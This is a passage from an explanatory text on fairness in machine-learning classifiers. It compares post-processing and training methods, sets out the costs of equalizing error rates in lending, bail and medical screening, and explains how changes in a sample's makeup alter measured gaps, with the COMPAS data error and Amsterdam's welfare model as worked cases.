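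*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also supports their conclusion. It splits training methods into an ordinary model and a separate adjustment, and the split versions perform almost exactly the same as the originals. However, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 83.3% accuracy for its own training method on a standard income dataset, against 80.3% for post-processing, with a gap between groups of about 2 points for both. Unprocessing would show whether the three-point difference in accuracy comes from how the training method narrows the gap or from better scores.

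Combining constrained training with post-processing, as Woodworth and colleagues suggested, has not helped much in practice. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models under an equalized odds constraint until the gap fell below a set level, then post-processed them. The results mostly lay between those of the two methods used alone.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested on seven image datasets whether 12 methods could narrow the gap between groups without making predictions worse for any group. Most did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary model. Training on randomly altered copies of the images, a technique not specific to fairness, helped most consistently.

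The results depend heavily on the dataset. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods, including separate thresholds for each group, on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute from 44 datasets. No method was consistently the best, and many changed the results by 0.01 or less. This does not refute Cruz and Hardt, because the methods in this comparison started from different models and left different gaps. But a developer cannot rely on a ranking of methods from somebody else's data.

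In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on artificial records with noise added to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Equalized odds post-processing was among the most reliable methods, while the reductions approach preserved accuracy but narrowed the gaps between groups less. The post-processing had an advantage because its corrections were chosen using a separate set of real records.

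Choosing thresholds on records not used for training may matter more than the choice of method. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's version of post-processing to 21 models in eight evaluations, two of which used the same data. With equalized odds as the constraint, the gap shrank in 12 of the 14 models where it had been above 20 points, but in only 3 of the 7 where it had been below 10. For loans to agricultural businesses, one model's gap grew from 7 to 18 points. Some of the failures arose because Narla chose the thresholds on the training records. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to how it will perform on new people. In a check with demographic parity as the constraint, two random forests whose gaps had grown showed smaller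 gaps than before once the thresholds were chosen on records not used for training.

### Without the protected attribute at decision time

A lender may not know its applicants' race, or the law may forbid it to treat them differently by race. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes this as a serious obstacle to post-processing. If the lender in our example has only the yes-or-no predictions, it has to use the same k and r in groups E and F. The gap in the TPR is then (k − r) × 20 points and the gap in the FPR (k − r) × 10 points. The difference between the TPR and the FPR within each group is also multiplied by k − r, so the gaps disappear only when k = r and every applicant has the same chance of a yes.

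A developer who can retrain the model has more options, because the other features may contain information about group membership. The reductions approach requires people's group membership in the training data but not when the classifier makes decisions. Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute as a feature to make the comparison fair, so their experiments do not show how much performance is lost when the classifier decides without it.

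*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives the best classifier, which adjusts the usual threshold for each person according to their probability of belonging to each group. Suppose, as a simplification, that the threshold should be 10 points higher for group E and 10 points lower for group F. Someone whose features suggest a 70% chance of belonging to group F would get a threshold 4 points lower, even if they actually belonged to group E. The lender never asks which group people belong to, but still treats them according to a guess about it. If the features reveal nothing about group, everyone gets the same correction.

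Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, offer another training method that does not use group membership at decision time. If the TPR is 80% in one group and 60% in the other, the overall TPR moves between those values as the mix of groups among good borrowers changes. The overall TPR stays the same for every mix only if the groups have the same TPR. The method therefore trains classifiers on data reweighted to different mixes and combines them so that the overall TPR changes as little as possible.

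The lender's record of people's groups may be partly wrong, for instance because their answers were randomly altered to protect their privacy. Suppose the record is right for 75% of people in groups E and F, whatever their outcome and prediction. If the lender used this record to apply the corrections from our example, the groups' TPRs would still differ by about 9 points. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) changes the linear program so that it chooses corrections by recorded group but equalizes the error rates of the true groups. This requires a first model that does not use the recorded group, because otherwise the developer could not work out the true groups' error rates from the noisy records.

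## What equal error rates cost, and whom

Equalizing error rates usually means giving up some decisions the decision-maker would have preferred. Hardt and colleagues measured how much profit a lender would lose by doing so. They compared Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months.

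The lender in the study makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A default therefore costs the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as turning away a good borrower. For people as a whole, the 82% threshold corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. Hardt and colleagues calculated the highest profit the lender could make under each of several rules.

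| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Single threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A lender that ignores race and applies a single threshold gives up almost no profit, but Black people who would repay have a much harder time getting a loan from it than white or Asian people who would. A lender that satisfies equal opportunity earns 6.5% less than this one, and a lender that satisfies equalized odds earns 19% less.

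The percentages are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. People with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on some account, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because a higher default rate makes the difference between the two criteria easier to see.

### The group that the score predicts worst

Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because credit scores are more accurate for white people than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use this accuracy to turn away more of the white defaulters. Under equalized odds it can't, because white defaulters would then be less likely to get a loan than other defaulters. The lender has to predict defaults in every group as badly as it does in the group where they are hardest to predict.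 It also lends more cautiously, so good borrowers in every group are slightly less likely to get a loan.

Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear the cost of poor predictions, because it can pay for better data and the applicants cannot. Without any constraint, a lender may not bother to learn how to predict outcomes for a small group. Equalized odds gives it a strong reason to do so, because the cost of predicting poorly for a group does not shrink with the group's size.

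When groups E and F from the previous section were equally large, equalized odds raised the overall error by 4.1 percentage points. If group F makes up only 1% of applicants, the best correction is the same, but the overall error rises by 6.5 points because nearly everyone is in group E, where the error goes from 20% to 26.6%. Under equal opportunity, the lender would instead leave decisions for group E unchanged and approve a random half of the people it had been refusing in group F. That raises the overall error by only about 0.1 points.

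The incentive works only if better data would narrow the gap. Better data might not have narrowed it in Broward County, where the false positive rates differed even though a model ranked Black and white defendants about equally well.

### What happens to the borrowers

When the lender approves half of the people it had been refusing in group F, 69% of the new borrowers default. A default hurts the borrower as well as the lender. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, therefore asked what fairness criteria do to the people they are supposed to protect. (Hardt is one of the authors.)

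In this model, a borrower's credit score goes up after repayment and down after a default, while people who are refused keep the same score on average. The bank lends to the safest applicants first. As it lends to more of a group, the group's average score rises, levels off, and then falls as loans reach people who will probably default. A bank that only wants profit stops before the average starts to fall, because the model assumes the bank is more cautious than a borrower should be, since it can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest.

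Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 members, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 600 have a 30% chance. Repaying adds 50 points to a person's credit score and defaulting takes away 100. On average, a loan adds 35 points for the safest people and 5 for those in the middle, and takes away 55 for the riskiest. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only to the 200 safest people. This gives the group a TPR of 36%.

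Now the bank has to satisfy equal opportunity. The other group is so much larger that the bank keeps its policy for that group and adjusts its lending to the disadvantaged group until the true positive rates match.

| TPR in the larger group | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Change in that group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 200 | +7.0 |
| 30% | 167 | +5.8 |
| 64% | 400 | +8.0 |
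| 82% | 700 | −8.5 |

The disadvantaged group gains at 64% from loans that the bank would otherwise have refused, but at 82% the bank has to lend to 300 of the riskiest people, and the group ends up worse off than if it had received no loans. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can do this kind of harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population.

Equal opportunity can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group, even when the larger group is better off. If 250 of every 1,000 people in the larger group have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 750 have a 70% chance, the bank approves only the first 250. That is 25% of the larger group, compared with 20% of the disadvantaged group. But the bank misses so many good borrowers in the larger group that the TPR there is only 30%, and matching that rate means lending less to the disadvantaged group.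 Liu and colleagues trace this result to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that started with the lower approval rate, though it can also lead to too many loans. Neither criterion is better for borrowers in every case.

The model covers only one round of lending, and in it a refusal does no damage on average. If refusals do harm people, extra lending looks better than it does in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank willing to give up some profit could instead choose the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most. The bank would need to know how loans affect people's scores, which is harder to find out than who repaid.

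### Public safety in Broward County

Equalizing error rates in bail decisions can harm victims of crime, among others. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, estimated this harm from the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share with a COMPAS score of 5 or more.

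Violent crime is lowest when one threshold applies to everybody. But that threshold detains 32% of Black defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of white defendants who would not. The table shows the effects of requiring some form of equality instead. Its "low risk" detainees are those whom the single threshold would have released.

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
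|---|---|---|
| Equal FPRs | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

Both rules detain 300 of 1,000 defendants. With equal false positive rates, 42 of the 300 are low-risk people, and 42 riskier people are released in their place. To equalize the rates, the court has to lower the detention threshold for white defendants and raise it for Black defendants, so the additional detainees are white and the additional people released are Black.

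If not reoffending is the favourable outcome, equal opportunity requires equal FPRs. Equalized odds would also require equal TPRs, and adding a requirement can't reduce the loss. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only the immediate effects of detention, not any long-term effects on the people detained and their communities. They also assumed that the court can only detain or release people, although they mention support services and supervision as alternatives.

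### How both groups can lose

In 2018, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that equal FPRs can leave both groups worse off. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, a court should detain everyone whose risk is at least 25%. On the Broward County data, the best way to equalize the FPRs is to set the threshold at 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants.

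The 2018 paper gives these two numbers the other way round, but this must be a slip. It later calls the threshold for white defendants too strict and the one for Black defendants too lenient, which makes sense only if white defendants have the lower threshold. Black defendants also had the higher FPR, so closing the gap requires raising their threshold. In the 2023 version, Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the argument with diabetes screening instead.

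Equal error rates harm white defendants because the court detains some whose risk is below 25%. At a risk of 17%, it takes about six detentions to prevent one crime, more than society was willing to accept. They also harm Black communities, because the court releases people with a risk between 25% and 31%. In most violent crimes the victim knows the offender, so the victims will mostly come from the same community.

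This argument is based on the sum of gains and losses across a whole group. A Black defendant with a 28% risk of committing a violent crime gains from being released, and 72% of such defendants would not commit one. The argument also depends on detention harming everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that a higher threshold for Black defendants might be justified if detaining them did more social harm.

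The argument is stronger in medicine, where the burdens and benefits of a test fall on the same person. To screen equal shares of Asian and white Americans for diabetes, doctors would have to raise the risk threshold from 1.5% to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans, and neither change would benefit anyone.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested whether this happens with real patients. Doctors use a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. If treatment becomes worthwhile at a risk of t, and p is the base rate, the value of a policy to a group is

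net benefit = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR × t/(1 − t)

Treating a person with risk r adds (r − t)/(1 − t) to the group's net benefit, before averaging over the group. This amount is positive when r is above t and negative when r is below t, so any threshold other than t lowers the group's net benefit, regardless of its effect on the gap in error rates.

Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained to reduce violations of equalized odds, to make other measures of performance more equal across groups, or to do better for the group with the worst predictions. They looked at groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and illnesses such as diabetes. The fairness methods typically gave no group a greater net benefit than an ordinary model with a well-chosen threshold. This result depends on the assumptions that errors in the recorded outcomes do not differ between groups and that doctors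 can treat everyone above the threshold. Many decision-makers have data that violate the first assumption, and the second does not hold for a university with limited places.

### Losses measured on biased records

If the records are biased, equalizing error rates can improve decisions while appearing to make them worse. Suppose an employer is choosing from two groups, J and K, of 1,000 applicants each. In each group, 500 applicants pass a test, of whom 400 would be good workers, and 500 fail, of whom 100 would be. The employer learns who is good from supervisors, who overlook 40% of the good workers in group K, whether or not they passed the test.

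According to the records, only 240 of the 500 people in group K who passed are good workers. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, rejecting everyone in the group agrees best with the records.

| Policy for group K | Errors according to the records | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 300 | 500 |
| Accept people who passed | 320 | 200 |

Equal opportunity leads to the better policy, even if the employer calculates it from the faulty records. The employer accepts everyone who passed in group J, which gives a TPR of 80%. To match this in group K, it has to accept 240 of the 300 recorded good workers, which it does by accepting everyone who passed. Measured accuracy in group K falls by 2 percentage points, but actual accuracy rises by 30.

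Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that equal opportunity can recover the best classifier from biased labels under assumptions like the ones here, where the groups are equally good and the supervisors overlook the same share of good workers among those who passed as among those who failed. Equalized odds would lead to a different policy, because the overlooked workers count as negatives and make the FPR appear to be 37% in group K, compared with 20% in group J.

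The 7% increase in Broward County is in arrests for violence, which people generally consider less biased than arrests for minor offences. Bias in the arrest records may account for some of the increase, but nobody can tell how much from those same records.

### When the loss is large or small

The loss from matching one error rate depends on how far the thresholds have to move and how many people fall between the old and new ones. People close to the original threshold add little to the loss, because the decision-maker was almost indifferent about them. If 100 white defendants have risks spread evenly between 17% and 25%, detaining them prevents 21 violent crimes, four fewer than the 25 needed to justify it.

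Moving a threshold twice as far changes the decision for about twice as many people, and they are on average twice as far from the original threshold, so the loss is about four times as large. Closing half of a gap in error rates therefore causes about a quarter of the loss that closing all of it would. A court or lender that can accept a small gap avoids the last part of the correction, where each further reduction in the gap causes the most loss.

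This may help explain why some studies find hardly any loss. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. The researchers reduced the differences in TPR between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. Reich and Vijaykumar's simulated lender, which also had to match only the TPR, lost about 3%.

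Equalized odds can cause the decision-maker a large loss even when the thresholds barely have to move. If the score is much more accurate for one group, the decision-maker has to give up that extra accuracy, and the loss is greatest when that group is large. The loss also grows when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as in lending, where a few more defaults can cancel the profit from many good loans.

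All these losses are relative to a decision-maker that already uses the best thresholds. A bank that underestimates how often a group repays lends too little to that group, so raising the group's TPR may increase the bank's profit. According to Liu and colleagues, such underestimates also make a fairness criterion less likely to harm borrowers.

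## How the makeup of the sample changes the measured gap

The gap in a lender's error rates can grow or disappear from one year to the next, even if the lender keeps the same score, threshold and rules. The TPR and FPR are averages over the people in the data, and different people may apply next year. Whether the averages change depends on how the new sample differs from the old one. The mathematics is simple in two cases: when people enter or leave the sample according to their outcome, and when they do so according to their score.

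### Adding people by outcome

Suppose group B in the four-cell table had twice as many people with a positive outcome, and the classifier was still right about the same share of them.

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 320 |
| False negatives | 40 | 80 |
| False positives | 160 | 160 |
| True negatives | 640 | 640 |
| Base rate | 20% | 33.3% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
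| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| PPV | 50% | 66.7% |
| Share marked positive | 32% | 40% |

The same thing happens with any other numbers. If we multiply both the true positives (TP) and the false negatives (FN) by k, the TPR becomes k × TP ÷ (k × TP + k × FN), and k cancels. The FPR does not change because it counts only people with negative outcomes. The PPV becomes k × TP ÷ (k × TP + false positives), which multiplies the odds that a positive prediction is right by k. In group B, those odds go from 1:1 to 2:1.

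Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, apply this to a hospital that adjusts a diagnostic model to satisfy equalized odds in 2019. The hospital still uses the model in 2023, after the disease has become more common in one group. They assume that, within each group, sick patients have the same mix of symptoms and test results as before, and so do healthy patients. The model then still satisfies equalized odds exactly in 2023, and any gap measured in 2019 would also be unchanged.

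Demographic parity and predictive parity usually do not persist when the base rates change. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after only if the changes happen to balance. For example, if the TPR exceeds the FPR by the same amount in both groups, both base rates have to move by the same number of points. They mention only a complicated condition for predictive parity, but it is simple in terms of odds. TPR/FPR is fixed in Chouldechova's identity, so two groups with equal PPVs keep them equal only if their base-rate odds change by the same factor.

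The fixed error rates also let the hospital estimate the new base rate before it knows who is ill. Since the share marked positive is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, the base rate is

p = (share marked positive − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In group B, the share marked positive rises to 40%, so the base rate must be (40 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 33.3%, which is correct. Asiaee and Aryan use estimates like this to choose new thresholds for organisations that must satisfy demographic parity.

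### Adding people by score

The lender that approves everyone with a score of 0.6 and refuses everyone with 0.2 had a TPR of 75% in group C and 43% in group D. Now suppose another 1,500 members of group C apply, all with a score of 0.2. The score is still calibrated, so 300 of them would repay.

| | Group C before | Group C after | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6, approved | 500 | 500 | 200 |
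| Score 0.2, refused | 500 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% | 28% |
| TPR | 75% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| FPR | 33.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The lender now satisfies equalized odds exactly, although it has not changed any of its earlier decisions and nobody in either group is better off. The same 500 members of group C get loans, and the only difference is that the lender has turned away 1,500 more members of that group.

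When selection into the sample depends only on the score, the numbers of positives and negatives at a given score change by the same factor. The share of positives at that score therefore stays the same, and so does calibration. The TPR combines people with different scores, whose numbers change by different factors, so the factors do not cancel. In group C, the TPR falls from 300/(300 + 100) to 300/(300 + 4 × 100). The PPV stays at 60% only because everyone the lender approves has the same score. If the lender approved people at several scores and one of those scores became more common, the PPV would change too.

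Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the same effect in bail decisions. Suppose prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences, and most of the people they charge are Black. The new defendants are unlikely to commit a violent crime, so the court releases them. The number of Black defendants the court detains unnecessarily stays the same, but the number who would not commit a violent crime goes up, so their FPR falls.

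In the Broward County data, the single threshold from the previous section detained 32% of the Black defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime and 14% of the white ones. Out of 1,000 such Black defendants, 320 were in jail. If the police arrested another 1,290 Black people who would not go on to commit a violent crime, and the court released them all, the FPR for Black defendants would fall to 320/2,290, or 14%. The gap would be gone, but the same 320 people would still be in jail.

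Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a review for the European Commission's research centre, notes that the measure can be manipulated this way, by arresting more innocent people and classifying them as low risk. The effect can also occur unintentionally, and in reverse. If a city stops arresting people for minor drug offences, it removes low-risk defendants from the denominator. If most of them were Black, the FPR for Black defendants goes up, and the bail algorithm looks more biased even though the reform spares many Black residents an arrest.

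The FPR still correctly describes the defendants it covers. After the additional arrests, a randomly chosen Black defendant who poses no danger has a 14% chance of detention. But the FPR doesn't measure how well Black residents are doing, because many of them became defendants only through the new policy.

### Why a change in the base rate always shows up somewhere

Adding people by outcome leaves the error rates alone but disturbs calibration, while adding them by score does the opposite. No change in a group's base rate can leave both alone, unless the score predicts perfectly. By Bayes' rule, at any score r,

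odds of a positive outcome at r = base-rate odds × (share of positives who score r ÷ share of negatives who score r)

The left-hand side stays the same if calibration is unaffected, and the fraction on the right stays the same if positives and negatives each keep the same distribution of scores. If both conditions hold, the base-rate odds can't change either.

An organisation whose base rate has shifted can therefore identify the kind of change by checking how often people with each score have a positive outcome and how the scores are distributed among people with each outcome. Assuming the wrong kind of change can lead to large errors. Suppose the only change in group C were 250 more applicants with a score of 0.2. The lender would then approve 40% of the group instead of 50%. If it assumed that the error rates were unchanged and used the formula above, it would conclude that the base rate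 had fallen from 40% to 16%, when the true figure is 36%.

Many real changes disturb both. In a recession, people with the same credit record default more often. If the share who repay in the original group C drops from 60% to 50% among people with the higher score and from 20% to 10% among people with the lower one, the score is no longer calibrated. The TPR rises from 75% to 83%, because the number of good borrowers falls by half among the people the lender refuses but only by a sixth among those it accepts. The FPR rises from 33% to 36%. Asiaee and Aryan list credit risk among the applications where their assumption may hold. They consider it most plausible when the underlying risk changes but the relation between features and outcomes doesn't. A recession would probably change that relation.

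### The extra reoffenders in ProPublica's file

ProPublica mistakenly left too many reoffenders in its COMPAS file, in effect running an experiment in adding people to a sample based on their outcomes. The economist Matias Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the number of defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment, as he explains in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

ProPublica had scores up to the end of 2014 and arrest records up to the end of March 2016. Measuring reoffending within two years required two years of records after each assessment, so the file should have excluded everyone assessed after 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied this cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. The file therefore includes 998 people assessed in the last nine months of 2014, all of whom reoffended within two years. Northpointe used the same data for its reply and did not notice the error.

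Barenstein removed the 998, which changed the figures for Black and white defendants as follows.

| | Black defendants, published → corrected | White defendants, published → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the file | 3,696 → 3,139 | 2,454 → 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51.4% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 30.2% |
| FPR | 44.8% → 44.8% | 23.5% → 23.5% |
| TPR | 72.0% → 72.1% | 52.3% → 51.2% |
| PPV | 63.0% → 54.6% | 59.1% → 48.6% |

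The correction removes only reoffenders, so the FPR stays the same, but the TPR could have changed. If most of the extra reoffenders had low scores, removing them would have raised the TPR. But 62% of them had a medium or high score, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders, so the mistake came very close to selecting people by outcome alone. Correcting it widens the gap in the TPR by only about one percentage point.

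The correction affects Northpointe's figures more. With the corrected data, fewer than half of the white defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again, and the difference in PPV between the groups grows from 4 to 6 percentage points. This is because the correction removes a third of the white reoffenders but only 29% of the Black ones, so the base-rate odds fall more for white defendants. The groups had nearly equal PPVs in the published file partly because of ProPublica's mistake.

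Including the 998 people also distorts the measured calibration. Without them, the share of people who reoffend is lower at every score from 1 to 10. Reoffenders begin to outnumber non-reoffenders at a score of about 5.3 in the published file and about 6.9 in the corrected one. A researcher who used the published file to find the score that corresponds to a 50% risk would set the threshold more than a point and a half too low.

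The exact cut-off date hardly matters. ProPublica also dropped non-reoffenders whose time in jail or prison prevented it from observing them for two years at liberty, which most affects people assessed shortly before April 2014. Barenstein tried a January 2014 cut-off to allow for this, and the reoffending rate for the whole file came to 36.3% instead of 36.2%. The rate stayed between 35% and 38% in every quarter from early 2013 to early 2014. The population in Broward County was fairly stable, and the way ProPublica constructed the file changed the base rate.

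### Moving a classifier to another state

A change in the relative size of the groups does not by itself affect the gap between them. If a county becomes more Hispanic but the characteristics of its Hispanic residents stay much the same, their TPR and FPR stay the same, and so do everyone else's. The overall TPR and FPR move towards those of the growing group.

Real places differ in more than the size of their groups. Taturyan and colleagues trained classifiers on Californian survey data to predict income while keeping the shares marked positive similar across racial groups, then applied them to 11 other states. With two established methods, the reductions approach and a form of post-processing, the share marked positive was lower in states where more of the residents were white. The share would have been the same in every state if the classifiers had marked exactly equal shares of every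 group positive in California and people of each race had been alike in all the states, so at least one of these conditions must not have been met.

Taturyan and colleagues' method holds the overall share of people marked positive close to a target chosen in advance. It stayed closer to that target than the other methods in all 11 states, but the share still varied somewhat from state to state. They attribute this variation to differences between the states other than the mix of groups, and their theory does not cover those differences. The result is only indirect evidence about equalized odds, because it concerns the share of people marked positive and not the errors among people with a given outcome. Still, it suggests that a developer who has equalized a rate across groups in California should measure it again elsewhere.

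### Easy and difficult cases

Equalized odds carries over from one hospital to another only if the model works the same way in both and the positives are equally hard to detect. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, explain why the second condition may fail. People with worse access to health care tend to seek help later, so their disease is often more advanced when they are scanned, and advanced disease can be easier to see. A model may then appear to serve them as well as other patients, or better, when it does not.

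Suppose a model looks for a disease in two groups of patients, and in one of them most patients with the disease come early.

| | Positives at an early stage | Early cases found | Late cases found | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good access to care | 70% | 60% | 90% | 69% |
| Poor access to care | 30% | 50% | 85% | 74.5% |

The model is worse at both stages for patients with poor access, yet their TPR is more than 5 points higher. An auditor who checked for equal opportunity would conclude that the other group was disadvantaged.

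Now suppose a screening programme leads patients with poor access to come to hospital sooner, and 70% of those with the disease are now at an early stage, as in the other group. Their TPR falls from 74.5% to 60.5%. The model has not changed and the patients are better off, but their apparent advantage of 5.5 points has become a disadvantage of 8.5 points. The second comparison is more accurate because the two groups now have the same mix of cases.

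Ferrante and Echeveste recommend recording how advanced a disease is, not just whether the patient has it, and taking special care when a model seems to perform as well or better for an under-represented group. They also note that equipment and imaging procedures vary between hospitals and tend to be worse where incomes are lower. As a result, a model can be less accurate for a poorer group at one hospital than at another, even if the patients have the same disease at the same stage. They do not measure how much the gaps vary between hospitals.

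### Amsterdam's welfare applicants

Amsterdam tested a model on one set of people, corrected it, and found different biases when it used the model on another. The city had built Smart Check to take over from caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that did not include gender, nationality or age. A positive outcome means that an application actually needs investigating, so a false positive is an applicant whom officials may summon to a meeting or visit at home without good reason.

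The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the results, with no consequences for the applicants. It then reweighted the training examples so that the model would wrongly flag fewer people with non-Western nationalities. After that, it piloted the model on all incoming applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who obtained the model and its results from the city. The table shows which applicants the model was more likely to flag wrongly.

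| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, testing | Nearly equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Before the pilot, the city had stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. By the end of the pilot, the model was wrongly flagging the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged. It also led to more investigations and was not much better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

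The reports that the bias changed direction are credible, with some reservations. The two accounts come from one joint investigation, so they do not independently confirm each other. For privacy reasons, the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those it had published.

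The reports also do not use the FPR. The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the group's total size, including people whose applications did need investigating. The figures from Lighthouse Reports for the original model show how much this choice of denominator affects the result.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
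|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did nothing wrong (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, and 70% more likely according to the FPR. The city's measure equals the FPR times the share of the group whose outcome is negative, so dividing the city's measure by the FPR gives that share, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. At these base rates, if the two groups had equal results on the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still be 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts.

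Unlike the FPR, the city's measure changes when only the base rates change. More than half of the training examples were positive, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare, so the base rates in the pilot were probably much lower than in the training data. But this cannot explain the reversal. If the base rates had fallen and moved closer together while the FPRs stayed the same, the non-Dutch applicants would have come out worse on the city's measure. In fact the Dutch applicants did, so either the difference in base rates widened or the FPRs changed.

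Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for the pilot, which would explain the large number of needless investigations, and that raising it would have been easy. It has no simple explanation for the change of direction. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, investigators may have judged applications differently once their decisions had consequences, and some of the change may be chance. The totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Comparing the model with the caseworkers might have helped, but it had replaced them entirely during the pilot. If the city had left a random tenth of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two on similar people over the same months.

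### Choosing the reference population

An error-rate gap depends on both the classifier and the population, so anyone reporting one has to decide which population it should describe. For most purposes, this is everyone the classifier will make a decision about, such as all welfare applicants in a given year. Records of past investigations are easier to obtain, as in Amsterdam, but they cover people someone had already found suspicious.

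With bail, the choice is harder because the police help determine who becomes a defendant. A court that wants to know how its score treats the people in front of it should use defendants. To learn how the whole system treats Black and white residents, one could instead count the people detained unnecessarily per 100,000 residents of each group. That figure would not improve if the police arrested another 1,290 harmless people. But it also includes the effects of differences in arrests that the score did not cause. Reporting both figures shows whether a change in the FPR comes from the court or from the police.

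Analysts can also reweight the data so that the groups have the same mix of cases. If half of the positives in each group were at an early stage, the model in the example would have a TPR of 75% for patients with good access to care and 67.5% for those with poor access. The comparison would then correctly identify the group that the model serves worse. This adjustment is reasonable because the stage of a disease affects how hard it is to detect, and the model does not influence the stage.

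Reweighting by the score itself gives the groups the same mix of scores. If the score is calibrated within groups and everyone faces the same threshold, this always makes the groups' error rates equal, because the risk distribution and the threshold determine both rates. The rates would be equal even if a bank ignored income and credit history and scored people only by ZIP code. The comparison can therefore reveal a miscalibrated score or different thresholds for different groups, but it cannot show whether one group's good borrowers are more likely to be refused.

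The same problem arises to a lesser degree with any characteristic that the score uses. Reweighting defendants by their number of past convictions, for instance, removes the part of the gap that comes from convictions. Whether that part should count against the score depends on whether it is fair to judge people by their convictions, which cannot be determined from the data. An analyst who reweights should therefore publish the original gap as well.

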